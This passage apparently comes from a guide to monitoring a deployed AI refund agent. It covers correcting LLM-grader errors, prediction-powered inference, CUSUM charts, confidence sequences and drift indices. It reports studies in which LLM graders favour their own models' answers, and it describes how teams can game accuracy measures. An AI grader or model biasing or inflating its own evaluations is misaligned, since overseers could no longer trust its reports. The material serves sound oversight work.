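Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind between the models being graded. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its catch rate, which gives 0.76 for the refund grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Because the formula divides by this difference, a low value magnifies errors in the other figures. In one biology comparison, applying one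 model's correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. A retailer that changes its agent's AI model should therefore remeasure its grader's error rates.

The formula fails if the grader never flags anything. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate may then both be zero, which leaves zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic check that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects.

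The cause was partly the design around the grader. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described faults in the order confirmation or the cart. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study covers only one ordering agent, but other companies can easily check whether their own grading form has a place for each kind of error that matters, and whether anything happens when the grader reports one.

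### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many grader judgements with a few human ones, without estimating the grader's catch and false-alarm rates separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, building on older ones from survey sampling. The retailer takes the grader's figure for the claims that nobody reviewed and subtracts the amount by which the grader overstated errors on the reviewed claims.

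```
grader's error rate on 19,600 unreviewed claims          7.8%
grader's error rate on 400 reviewed claims   (31 / 400)  7.75%
human error rate on the same 400             (20 / 400)  5.0%

estimate = 7.8% − (7.75% − 5.0%) = 5.05%
```

A bad grader makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the human labels measure the grader's net mistake directly. The margin here is about 2.2 percentage points by Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula, slightly wider than with human reviews alone. The grader disagrees with the human reviewers on 4.8% of claims, almost as many as the 5% that are wrong, so it adds slightly more noise than it removes.

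*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight to give the grader:

```
estimate = human error rate on reviewed claims
           + w × (grader's rate on unreviewed claims
                  − grader's rate on reviewed claims)
```

This is the original method when w = 1, and it ignores the grader when w = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for yes-or-no labels. For the refund grader, that weight is about 0.49, which narrows the margin to 1.7 points. Without a grader, employees would have to review about 640 claims instead of 400 to get the same precision.

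| Method | Typical estimate when 5% are wrong | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 7.8% | 0.4 |
| 400 human reviews alone | 5% | 2.1 |
| Grader with the correction formula | 5% | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 5% | 1.7 |

The uncorrected grader has by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is wrong. The margin depends only on how many claims it judged, so grading more claims would make the wrong estimate look even more certain.

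These methods depend on how the retailer chooses the human-reviewed claims. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown answer itself, every method tested gives biased results, including using human labels alone. Appeals produce labels of this kind. The paper also warns against using the same labels both to build a predictor and to correct it. If an engineer rewrote the grader's instructions until they worked well on the 400 reviewed claims, the grader would perform better on those claims than on the other 19,600, and the correction would be too small.

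The labels must also be recent. In week 9 the grader's estimate is 10.8%. If the retailer reused its correction of 2.8 points from the first eight weeks, prediction-powered inference would give 8.0%, but the true rate is 9%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias if the grader's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same. In that case the retailer could use labels from all eight earlier weeks, which would cut its margin to about 1.1 points. But if the new errors are harder for the grader to catch, the formula fails and only fresh labels help. A retailer worried about unexpected changes should prefer a new random sample each week, even though this gives a wider margin.

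### Graders that favour their own model

A retailer might use the same AI model for its agent and its grader. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this biases the grading. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks were for the same answer, a model would not appear biased just because it wrote better answers.

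All eight models favoured their own work, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing the authors' names reduced this preference by 0.09 places. In simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the preference was about half as strong, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Earlier findings were more mixed. *UDA* (2025) found that some models over-rated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others under-rated theirs by up to 38%. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a model can seem biased only because its competitors wrote worse answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each model's scores with trusted reference judgements.

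Writing style may explain much of the preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, so the sets contained none of the models' own writing. When the models did not know who had made each selection, the preference reversed slightly. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In an earlier study cited by Ansari and colleagues, some graders gave high scores to long answers even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

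The retailer can reduce these effects by giving the grader the claim, the evidence and the verdict, but not the agent's name or its written reason. It should also choose a grader from a different developer, partly because a grader built on the agent's own model may misread a photograph in the same way the agent did. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from several model families. Graders on a panel can still make the same mistakes, so the retailer would need human labels to measure how often the panel is wrong.

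### When the grader changes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) cautioned that scores for single answers may shift if the grading model changes, probably more than comparisons between two answers would.

Suppose the supplier improves the refund grader so that it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags only 2% of correct decisions. The agent still gets 5% of decisions wrong, but the reported error rate falls from 7.8% to 6.4%. If the retailer kept using the old correction, it would wrongly conclude that errors had fallen to 3.2%.

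To prevent this, each label should include the version of the grader and of its instructions, just as each decision record should include the agent's version. Before switching to a new grader, the retailer should run both graders on the same human-labelled claims and estimate the new error rates. Fiedler notes that practitioners' guidance already recommends this kind of rerun. The retailer can also grade every claim with both versions for a few weeks to separate a change in the agent from a change in the grader.

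Suppliers can change a model without changing its name, as the faults at Anthropic in 2025 showed. The retailer could catch some of these changes by having the grader judge the same few hundred claims every week. If its verdicts shift by more than they normally vary, the grader has changed. Employees would do better to invent these claims, because the retailer deletes the content of real ones after 21 weeks. Several of the invented claims should include a courier's note that contradicts the customer.

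## Building the accuracy series and detecting a fall

Suppose employees review a random 400 of each week's 20,000 claims and finish within a few days. To turn the resulting labels into a series, the retailer still has to assign each one to a week and work out how much a weekly figure can vary by chance.

### Dating each decision by when the agent made it

A label belongs to the week of the decision, even if it arrives much later. The table shows what happens if labels are counted in the week they arrive instead, assuming that a quarter of the labels for each week's decisions arrive in each of the next four weeks.

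| Week | Accuracy of decisions made that week | Accuracy of decisions whose labels arrived that week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 94% |
| 11 | 91% | 93% |
| 12 | 91% | 92% |
| 13 | 91% | 91% |

In the last column, a sudden fall looks like a slow decline that starts a week late. Someone looking for the cause would probably suspect a gradual change in customers' claims, not an edit to the instruction in week 9.

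Accuracy figures for recent cohorts are provisional because some errors have not yet come to light. This matters most for evidence that arrives without the retailer looking for it, such as appeals and returned parcels. If 60% of errors surface within 30 days, the retailer will then know of 1,080 errors from week 9, or 5.4% of that week's claims. The fair comparison is with the 3% it knew about 30 days after an earlier week. Compared with the final figure of 5% for earlier weeks, 5.4% would look like almost no change.

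The chart should therefore mark provisional cohorts, for example with a dashed line, and compare them only with cohorts of the same age. DataRobot's *Accuracy tab*, the manual for a commercial monitoring tool, describes a similar chart. By default, each point is dated by the time of the prediction request. Below the chart, the tool shows how many predictions from each period have outcomes and how many don't, and users can download a list of those without outcomes.

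### Choosing the period and attaching an interval

With 400 reviews a week at 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points. A shorter period produces results sooner but with a wider margin.

| Period | Claims reviewed | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 57 | 5.7 |
| Week | 400 | 2.1 |
| Four weeks | 1,600 | 1.1 |

The margin of error for a single day is wider than the whole fall in week 9. A four-week period has a narrow margin, but one covering weeks 7 to 10 would average two good weeks with two bad ones and show 93%. A one-week period suits this agent and also averages out any difference between weekdays and weekends.

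The usual formula for the margin is unreliable for small samples. If employees reviewed 20 claims and found no errors, it would give 100% accuracy with a margin of zero, but an agent that got 14% of claims wrong would produce that result about one time in 20. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, handle small samples better. DataRobot requires at least 100 predictions with known outcomes before it shows accuracy, but 100 reviews at 95% accuracy have a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The manual's list of details for each data point includes the number of predictions but no margin, so users would have to calculate it.

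Comparing two neighbouring weeks gives only weak evidence of a fall, even with 400 reviews in each. If the sample contained 20 errors in week 8 and 36 in week 9, measured accuracy would have fallen by 4 points, only slightly more than the 3.5-point margin of error on the difference.

### Marking every change on the chart

The chart needs a mark wherever the AI model, instruction, policy, tools or grader changed, and wherever reviewers received new guidance. Part of the retailer's series might look like this:

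| Week of decision | Wrong, of 400 reviewed | Accuracy (95% interval) | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 95.5% (93.5% to 97.5%) | New grader version |
| 7 | 29 | 92.8% (90.2% to 95.3%) | None |
| 8 | 21 | 94.8% (92.6% to 96.9%) | None |
| 9 | 34 | 91.5% (88.8% to 94.2%) | Instruction 15 replaces 14 |
| 10 | 37 | 90.8% (87.9% to 93.6%) | None |

The chart needs to mark changes in how accuracy is measured as well as changes to the agent. If the retailer switches graders, it can plot the figures from both for the weeks they run side by side, then start a new line. A new refund policy also breaks the series, because the same decision may be right under policy 7 and wrong under policy 8. When only some copies of the agent receive a new instruction, each version needs its own line until the release is complete.

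A mark shows only that two things happened at about the same time, but that is often the best place to start. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which US borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. For one model, the monitoring signalled a change in January 2005, the month of the model's first annual retraining since monitoring began. Someone without a record of the retraining might have looked for an explanation in the housing market. A supplier's unannounced changes remain a problem, because nobody can mark them.

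### Splitting the total by type of case

Overall accuracy can fall even if the agent hasn't become worse at any type of claim. Suppose 80% of claims are easy, such as a parcel that never left the depot, and 20% are hard, such as a dispute about who broke a kettle. The agent decides 98% of easy claims and 83% of hard ones correctly. If the share of hard claims doubles to 40% and the agent remains as accurate on each type, its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 92%.

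```
before:  0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 83% = 95%
after:   0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 83% = 92%
```

This input drift lowers the total by 3 points, almost as much as the faulty instruction does. The 600 extra errors a week harm customers, but rewriting the instruction would be the wrong response.

A change in the mix of claims can also hide a fall in accuracy. If the agent's accuracy dropped to 97% on easy claims and 79% on hard ones while hard claims shrank to 10% of all claims, the retailer would see overall accuracy rise slightly, to 95.2%.

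The retailer can fix this by plotting each type separately, along with a standardised total that keeps the weights at 80 and 20 whatever the actual mix. In the Christmas example, the standardised total stays at 95%. The retailer should define the types by facts about the claim, such as its value or whether a courier's note exists. If it used the agent's confidence instead, claims could move between types when the model changes.

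Splitting the sample widens the margins. A random sample of 400 claims would include only about 80 hard ones, with a margin of 8.2 points. If employees reviewed 200 of each type and weighted the results, the margin for hard claims would narrow to 5.2 points. The margin for the total would also narrow, to 1.9 points, because the extra reviews go to the claims where results vary most.

Xu's mortgage study suggests how much of a chart's movement can come from the cases. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance, so early repayments can rise well above a model's prediction even if the link between its scores and who repays early stays the same. Xu tracked a monthly measure of how well the model ranked loans. To see how much of its variation the cases could explain, Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of repayments, and used a fixed link with the scores to simulate which loans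 were repaid. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in the measure from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025.

Most of the movement therefore did not require a change in how the scores related to repayment. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%, and they cover only one kind of loan. For a model that Xu had not changed since 2003, the simulation explained less, about 60%.

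### False alarms from repeated tests

Guan and colleagues' review of medical AI gives a simple alarm rule, which is to compare current performance with a baseline and act when it falls short by more than a set tolerance. With a baseline of 95% and a tolerance of 2 points, the retailer would act whenever the weekly figure dropped below 93%. But even when nothing has changed, random variation in a sample of 400 will push the figure below 93% in about 3% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 80%.

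Using a standard statistical test each week does not solve this. A 5% test gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks by design, so over a year:

```
chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93
```

In the sample series, a one-sided test of this kind would have raised a false alarm over the 29 errors in week 7, two weeks before anything went wrong. The retailer could expect two or three false alarms a year, and staff who had investigated several might not look closely at the real alarm in week 9.

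Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, explains that any test designed for a single sample will eventually give a false alarm if someone repeats it indefinitely, however stable the model is. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this by simulating 1,000 streams of random results whose true average never changed. They recalculated an ordinary bound, with a 10% error limit, as each stream grew. The share of streams with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

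The retailer could correct for this by dividing the 5% among the year's 52 tests. It would then act only when it found 36 or more errors in a week. That rule would still have about a 50% chance of catching the week 9 fault in the fault's first week. It would be slow to catch smaller faults, because it ignores evidence from earlier weeks. If the error rate rose from 5% to 7%, the retailer would take about 13 weeks on average to detect the change.

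### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one week to the next. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and notes its use in both quality control and the detection of concept drift. For the refund agent, let X be the number of wrong decisions among the week's 400 reviews:

```
S = max(0, S + X − 27.3)
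alarm when S reaches 8
```

The retailer expects 20 errors when the agent is working normally and wants to detect a rise to 36. The reference value, 27.3, is the count at which the evidence for the two error rates balances:

```
400 × ln(0.95 / 0.91) / ln[(0.09 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.91)] = 27.3
```

A week with more errors than this raises S, and a week with fewer lowers it. S never drops below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot build up credit that would hide a later fall. Applied to the sample series, the chart gives:

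| Week | X | X − 27.3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | −9.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 29 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 21 | −6.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 34 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 37 | 9.7 | 16.4 (alarm) |

The unlucky result in week 7 barely affects S. S falls just short of the threshold in week 9 and crosses it in week 10. It was last at zero in week 8, which suggests that the change began in week 9.

When the true error rate rises to 9%, S climbs by 8.7 a week on average. The alarm comes in the first week about half the time and within two weeks about 90% of the time. If the error rate stays at 5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 24 years, or a 4% chance in any year. The chart also catches a rise to 7% sooner than the corrected weekly test, in about 6 weeks on average instead of 13.

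According to the manual from SAS, a statistics software company, users choose both numbers in the rule to give long runs without an alarm when the process is on target and short runs after a shift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter, describes a typical setting that is designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm once in 465 observations on average. The week 9 fault is easier to detect because it shifts the count by almost four standard deviations. The retailer can follow an international standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, that covers cumulative sums for counts as well as measurements.

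The number of reviews matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose the retailer took the 1,000 reviews of a yearly audit and spread them over the year, at about 20 a week. The expected number of errors would rise from 1 to 1.8, and the reference value would be about 1.36. S would then climb by only 0.44 a week:

```
400 reviews a week:  8 / 8.7  = 0.9 weeks
 20 reviews a week:  8 / 0.44 = 18 weeks
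```

In practice, the first figure is closer to 1.6 weeks because the retailer counts errors only at the end of each week. The agent makes about 1,300 extra errors in that time, compared with 14,400 in 18 weeks. The faster plan needs about 20 times as many reviews. At five minutes a claim, 400 reviews take 33 hours, roughly one employee's working week.

The chart's weak point is its baseline. The retailer estimates the normal error rate from eight weeks of reviews, so the true normal count could plausibly be 23 errors a week instead of 20. The retailer would then get a false alarm about every year and a half instead of once every 24 years.

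### Confidence sequences

Managers often want to see the current accuracy with an honest interval, not just an alarm. An ordinary 95% interval is honest only if they look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remains valid however often they look. The difference lies in where the guarantee applies:

```
ordinary intervals:   at each look, the interval contains the true value
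                      with probability 95%
confidence sequence:  with probability 95%, the intervals contain the true
                      value at every look
```

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. Their own methods require no fixed end date and allow the user to stop for any reason. For right-or-wrong labels, their simplest formula becomes:

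```
accuracy so far ± 0.85 × √[ (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4 / 0.05)) / t ]
```

Here t is the number of reviews so far. The term ln ln(2t) accounts for checking the results any number of times, and it grows slowly, from 2.0 at a thousand reviews to 2.7 at a million.

After eight weeks and 3,200 reviews, this formula gives a margin of 3.7 points, almost five times the ordinary margin of 0.8. Much of the excess comes from allowing for results as variable as coin tosses, when the agent is in fact nearly always right. Howard and colleagues also developed versions that adapt to the variation in the data. In one of their comparisons, the best sequence stayed within twice the ordinary width across a very wide range of sample sizes. If that held for refund claims, the margin after eight weeks would be at most about 1.5 points.

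A company that plans to monitor for only a year can use narrower intervals than one that monitors indefinitely. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct intervals that are valid from a chosen starting point to a chosen end, but not beyond it. If the company first checks accuracy after week 8 and stops at week 52, their formula gives intervals about 1.4 times as wide as ordinary ones. The guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample at the first check, which 3,200 reviews should provide.

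Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build an alarm for rising error rates. They calculate the highest plausible error rate for the model when it was first tested, add a tolerance, and raise an alarm when the lowest plausible current error rate exceeds the sum, so the method ignores changes that do no serious harm. In one test, they gave a small image-recognition model distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, although it looked the mildest to a person. The method also works when labels arrive late and in batches.

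A confidence sequence on its own describes average accuracy since monitoring began. That average falls slowly after a fault because it still includes the good weeks before it. The usual solution is to start a new sequence every week and raise an alarm as soon as any of them detects a fall. This weakens the retailer's guarantee from a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm to an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms. Setting each sequence's false-alarm chance at 1% would raise that minimum to 100 weeks.

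### Test martingales

A related method treats monitoring as a bet. The retailer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets, claim by claim, that the agent's error rate has risen from 5% to 9%. A wrong decision multiplies its money by 1.8 (9% divided by 5%), and a right one multiplies it by 0.958 (91% divided by 95%). If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair:

```
0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.958 = 1
```

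A martingale is the running total of a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler starts with £1, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £100 to 1%, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks the total. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this as an alarm rule, so that reaching 100 counts as strong evidence of a change.

Once the error rate is 9%, a typical week multiplies the money by about 245, so a bet that began in week 9 would pass £100 almost at once. A bet that began in week 1 would first shrink by a factor of about 100 in each normal week, leaving less than a trillionth of a pound after eight weeks. Winning that back would take another seven or eight weeks. Vovk and colleagues describe this weakness and fix it by measuring growth from the lowest point so far. For the refund agent, that gives the cumulative-sum chart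 again, where an S of 8 means the money has grown about 155-fold from its lowest point.

The refund bet needs two known error rates. Conformal test martingales, the kind that Vovk and colleagues study, need neither. They score how strange each new case is, for example by how far a prediction missed, and rank it among all the cases so far:

```
p = (cases with a lower score + a random share of the ties) / all cases so far
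```

If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The martingale tracks the winnings from betting that new cases will land near one end more often than chance would predict. Steady winnings are evidence that recent cases differ from earlier ones.

To test the method, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the data to red wines. With one small neural network, the alarm typically came after 55 red wines. Other models took longer, and the delay also depended heavily on the score. For one type of model, it was typically 156 wines when the score kept the direction of the error and 720 when it kept only the size. In some runs, the red wines stopped looking unusual before enough evidence had built up, and the martingale stopped growing, so a slow monitor may miss a change altogether.

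These martingales react to any change in the data, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to tolerate mild changes in the kinds of cases that arrive. It runs two martingales, the first using only the inputs and the second also using the correct answers. When the first detects a shift, the second begins to reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones. If both raise an alarm, the input drift is too large to adjust for. If only the second does, the system diagnoses concept drift.

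On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 cases on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537 to 803. Those figures are for settings that limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. When both methods allowed occasional false alarms, as a cumulative-sum chart does, WATCH's advantage mostly disappeared. It was clearly faster on one dataset (143 cases against 193), slightly faster on another and no faster on the third. All three datasets involved predicting numbers with small neural networks, so the results are weak evidence of detection speed on refund claims.

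Faults that affect only some cases are harder to detect. Farran built another monitor of this type, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. It detected changes about as often as the best alternatives but took much longer when only part of the data had changed. The week 9 fault affects only claims with a courier's note, so a separate chart for those claims would show a much steeper fall than the total does.

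For the refund agent, the cumulative-sum chart is the best choice because the retailer has a clear baseline and knows how large a fall it wants to catch. A confidence sequence would also be useful for reporting. Conformal martingales make more sense where nobody can say in advance what a fault would look like. Companies may have to assemble these tools themselves. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications and found that automated and customisable monitoring solutions were scarce.

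### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not how to respond. The manual for a software package, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), deliberately leaves the response to the user. By contrast, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study that classifies social media posts, describes a test that automatically triggers a refit of the classifier once its error passes a set multiple of the original level. That is reasonable for a research tool that is easy to refit, but an automatic response for the refund agent could easily address the wrong problem.

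Xu links different alarms to different responses. If a mortgage model predicts too many or too few repayments overall, the team adjusts the general level of its predictions. If the model's scores have become less closely related to who repays, the team reviews the model. From 2016 onwards, both models Xu tracked triggered the first alarm, but neither triggered the second on its main test. A team following the rule would have adjusted both models without a full review. A more sensitive test did detect a weaker link between scores and repayment in one of them in April 2018, so whether that model needed a review depended partly on the choice of test.

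The retailer can write a similar plan, using the split by case type and the marks on the chart.

| What the chart shows | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The total falls, but each case type is steady | A harder mix of claims | Send more hard claims to employees |
| One type falls just after a marked change | The change | Restore the previous version |
| All types fall, with no marked change | An unannounced change by a supplier | Rerun a fixed set of invented claims and contact the supplier |
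| The grader's figure falls, but human labels are steady | A change in the grader | Remeasure the grader's mistakes |

Somebody should first spend an hour checking the measurement itself, including whether any records are missing and whether the sample was random. A second reviewer can relabel the decisions marked wrong that week, mixed with some marked right, without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts.

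How sure the retailer needs to be depends on how disruptive the response is. Restoring version 14 of the instruction takes minutes, and little is lost if the alarm turns out to be false. Waiting for proof that version 15 caused the fall would mean 800 extra errors a week. If the retailer stopped the agent, however, employees would have to decide all 20,000 claims, which at five minutes each is full-time work for about 42 people. The retailer might do that only if restoring the old instruction failed, or if the errors were far more serious than wrongly refusing a claim for a kettle.

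Solozobov warns that alarms about harmless changes reduce trust and can lead to unnecessary retraining. He also says that the link between signal and action needs to be calibrated for each system. One way is to set two thresholds. At an S of 4, an engineer looks at the marks and the split. At 8, a named manager must restore the last good version or explain in writing why not. Both people need to know their role before an alarm.

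After the repair, the retailer sets S back to zero but keeps the old baseline. If it recalculated the baseline from weeks 9 and 10, it would treat 91% as normal, and the chart would not raise an alarm if the repair had failed.

### How a team can game the measure

Once managers reward a team for the accuracy figure, the team can raise it without improving the decisions, sometimes by methods that look like good practice. For example, if the team sent every hard claim to employees, the agent's accuracy would immediately rise from 95% to 98%, although it decided no claim better than before. That may be a sensible policy, but the chart would have to show that the agent was deciding 16,000 claims a week instead of 20,000.

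A team can also miss a gradual decline if it resets the baseline with each new version. Five updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points would take it from 95% to 91%. No single update would be likely to trigger an alarm, since 0.8 points is only about three extra errors in 400 reviews. The retailer can catch the decline by keeping a second chart that always compares the agent's accuracy with the original 95%.

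Labeling can also make accuracy look better than it is. Reviewers who report to the team may give the agent the benefit of the doubt, or mark awkward cases "policy unclear", which removes them from the count. A slow team can leave bad cohorts provisional for months. The retailer should therefore report the number of excluded claims and set a date after which a cohort's figure becomes final. It should also investigate an unexplained rise in accuracy as it would a fall, using a second cumulative sum to detect rises. A jump to 97% with no mark on the chart to explain it may mean that the reviewers have become lenient.

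The most useful protection is to fix the rules before seeing the results. Xu registered the time periods, tolerance and hypotheses before downloading the loan data, so readers can see that the main alarm in the published analysis is not the one first registered. The retailer could date and sign a short document stating the standard for a right decision, the sampling method, the case types, the baseline and the alarm threshold. Someone outside the team should draw each week's sample after the agent has made its decisions, so that nobody knows in advance which claims will be sampled.

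## Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

The retailer can detect a fault within a week or two because its employees can judge most refund claims in a few minutes. For many other decisions, reviewers can't tell from the file whether the decision was right, because the event that will determine this hasn't happened yet.

Solozobov calls the time between such a decision and its outcome label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, though payment companies often use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate a fraud model. In medicine it can last months or years. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next 12 months. If the lender's model is accurate, about five will default,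 but the lender can't finish counting until the year is over.

Some of the refund agent's errors also go undetected until a parcel comes back. Naveed and colleagues note that companies use changes in the data as a stand-in for performance because correct answers are so often missing while a system runs. Other stand-ins are based on the model's confidence or its disagreement with other models. Each relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

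### Averaging the agent's confidence

Suppose the agent makes four decisions with stated confidence of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. If each figure is the true chance that the decision is right, the average is the expected accuracy:

```
estimated accuracy = (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.91
```

The estimate of 91% is available as soon as the agent decides. It holds only while the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 0.90 confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under this condition, average confidence matches accuracy in the long run.

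The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) calculates it by sorting decisions into ten bands of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of decisions. Two bands are enough to show how it works. Suppose the instruction introduced in week 9 makes the agent wrong more often but no less confident, and employees review 400 claims:

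| Confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Right in a normal week | Right in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 320 | 0.98 | 312 (97.5%) | 298 (93.1%) |
| Below 0.9 | 80 | 0.86 | 68 (85%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| All | 400 | 0.956 | 380 (95%) | 364 (91%) |

```
calibration error, normal week = 0.8 × |0.98 − 0.975| + 0.2 × |0.86 − 0.85|  = 0.006
calibration error, week 9      = 0.8 × |0.98 − 0.931| + 0.2 × |0.86 − 0.825| = 0.046
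```

Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 95.6% in both weeks, which is 0.6 points too high in the normal week and 4.6 points too high in week 9. The estimate is never off by more than the calibration error, but the retailer can't calculate that error during the blind period because it doesn't have the outcome labels.

Some miscalibration can be corrected. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), models' raw probabilities are well known to be overconfident, so analysts fit an adjustment to labelled cases and apply it to new ones. The paper argues that existing methods do poorly when one answer is much rarer than another, as is common in medical images, so its method adjusts the probabilities for each answer separately. The retailer has four times as many approvals as denials, so it could adjust the two separately as well.

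A calibration adjustment also typically becomes less accurate when the inputs shift. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that adapts the calibration to the new inputs. This helps if harder claims begin to arrive and hard claims are still as hard as before, but not if the right answers for the same inputs change, which is called concept drift. Solozobov cites a finding by Kivimäki and colleagues that every confidence-based estimator eventually fails under concept drift. The estimated accuracy is then usually too high.

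### The population stability index

Banks commonly ignore the model's confidence and check whether the applicants have changed. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each group now with the share in a reference period:

```
index = sum over groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

p = share of cases in the group now
q = share of cases in the group in the reference period
```

Suppose the refund claims shift from 80% easy and 20% hard to 60% easy and 40% hard:

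```
easy:  (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = 0.058
hard:  (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139
index                                  = 0.196
```

This is just under 0.2, the level at which companies usually raise an alarm. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) repeats another rule of thumb, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change and more than 0.25 means a substantial one.

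The index measures how much the mix has changed, not whether the change does any harm. If the agent decides 98% of easy claims and 83% of hard ones correctly, four situations compare as follows:

| Situation | Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week, 20% hard claims | 0 | 95% |
| Hard claims rise to 40% | 0.196 | 92% |
| Hard claims fall to 5% | 0.234 | 97% |
| Week 9 fault, 20% hard claims | 0 | 91% |

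Only the fall in hard claims triggers the alarm, even though that change makes the agent more accurate. The week 9 fault does the most damage, but the index stays at zero because customers send the same claims as before. Applying the index to the agent's verdicts might not help either. If 400 of the 800 extra errors were wrong approvals and 400 were wrong denials, the agent would still approve 16,000 claims and deny 4,000.

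Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The index can't reveal causes outside the model, such as a salesperson whose phone manner affects the result. It also can't distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how a company measures them. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. Similarly, if a courier started writing "box marked" instead of "box crushed", the refund claims would appear to have changed.

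The fixed thresholds also don't account for the number of cases. If a small shop's agent decides 20 claims a week, the index would exceed 0.2 by chance in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) replaces the threshold with a statistical test that accounts for sample size. But with 20,000 claims a week, this test would flag a rise in hard claims from 20% to 20.6%, even though that rise lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. According to the same paper, one very small group can also dominate the index and cause a false alarm. The retailer would do better to choose a threshold from its own records, based on how large a shift in each type of claim has accompanied a real loss of accuracy.

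### Disagreement between models

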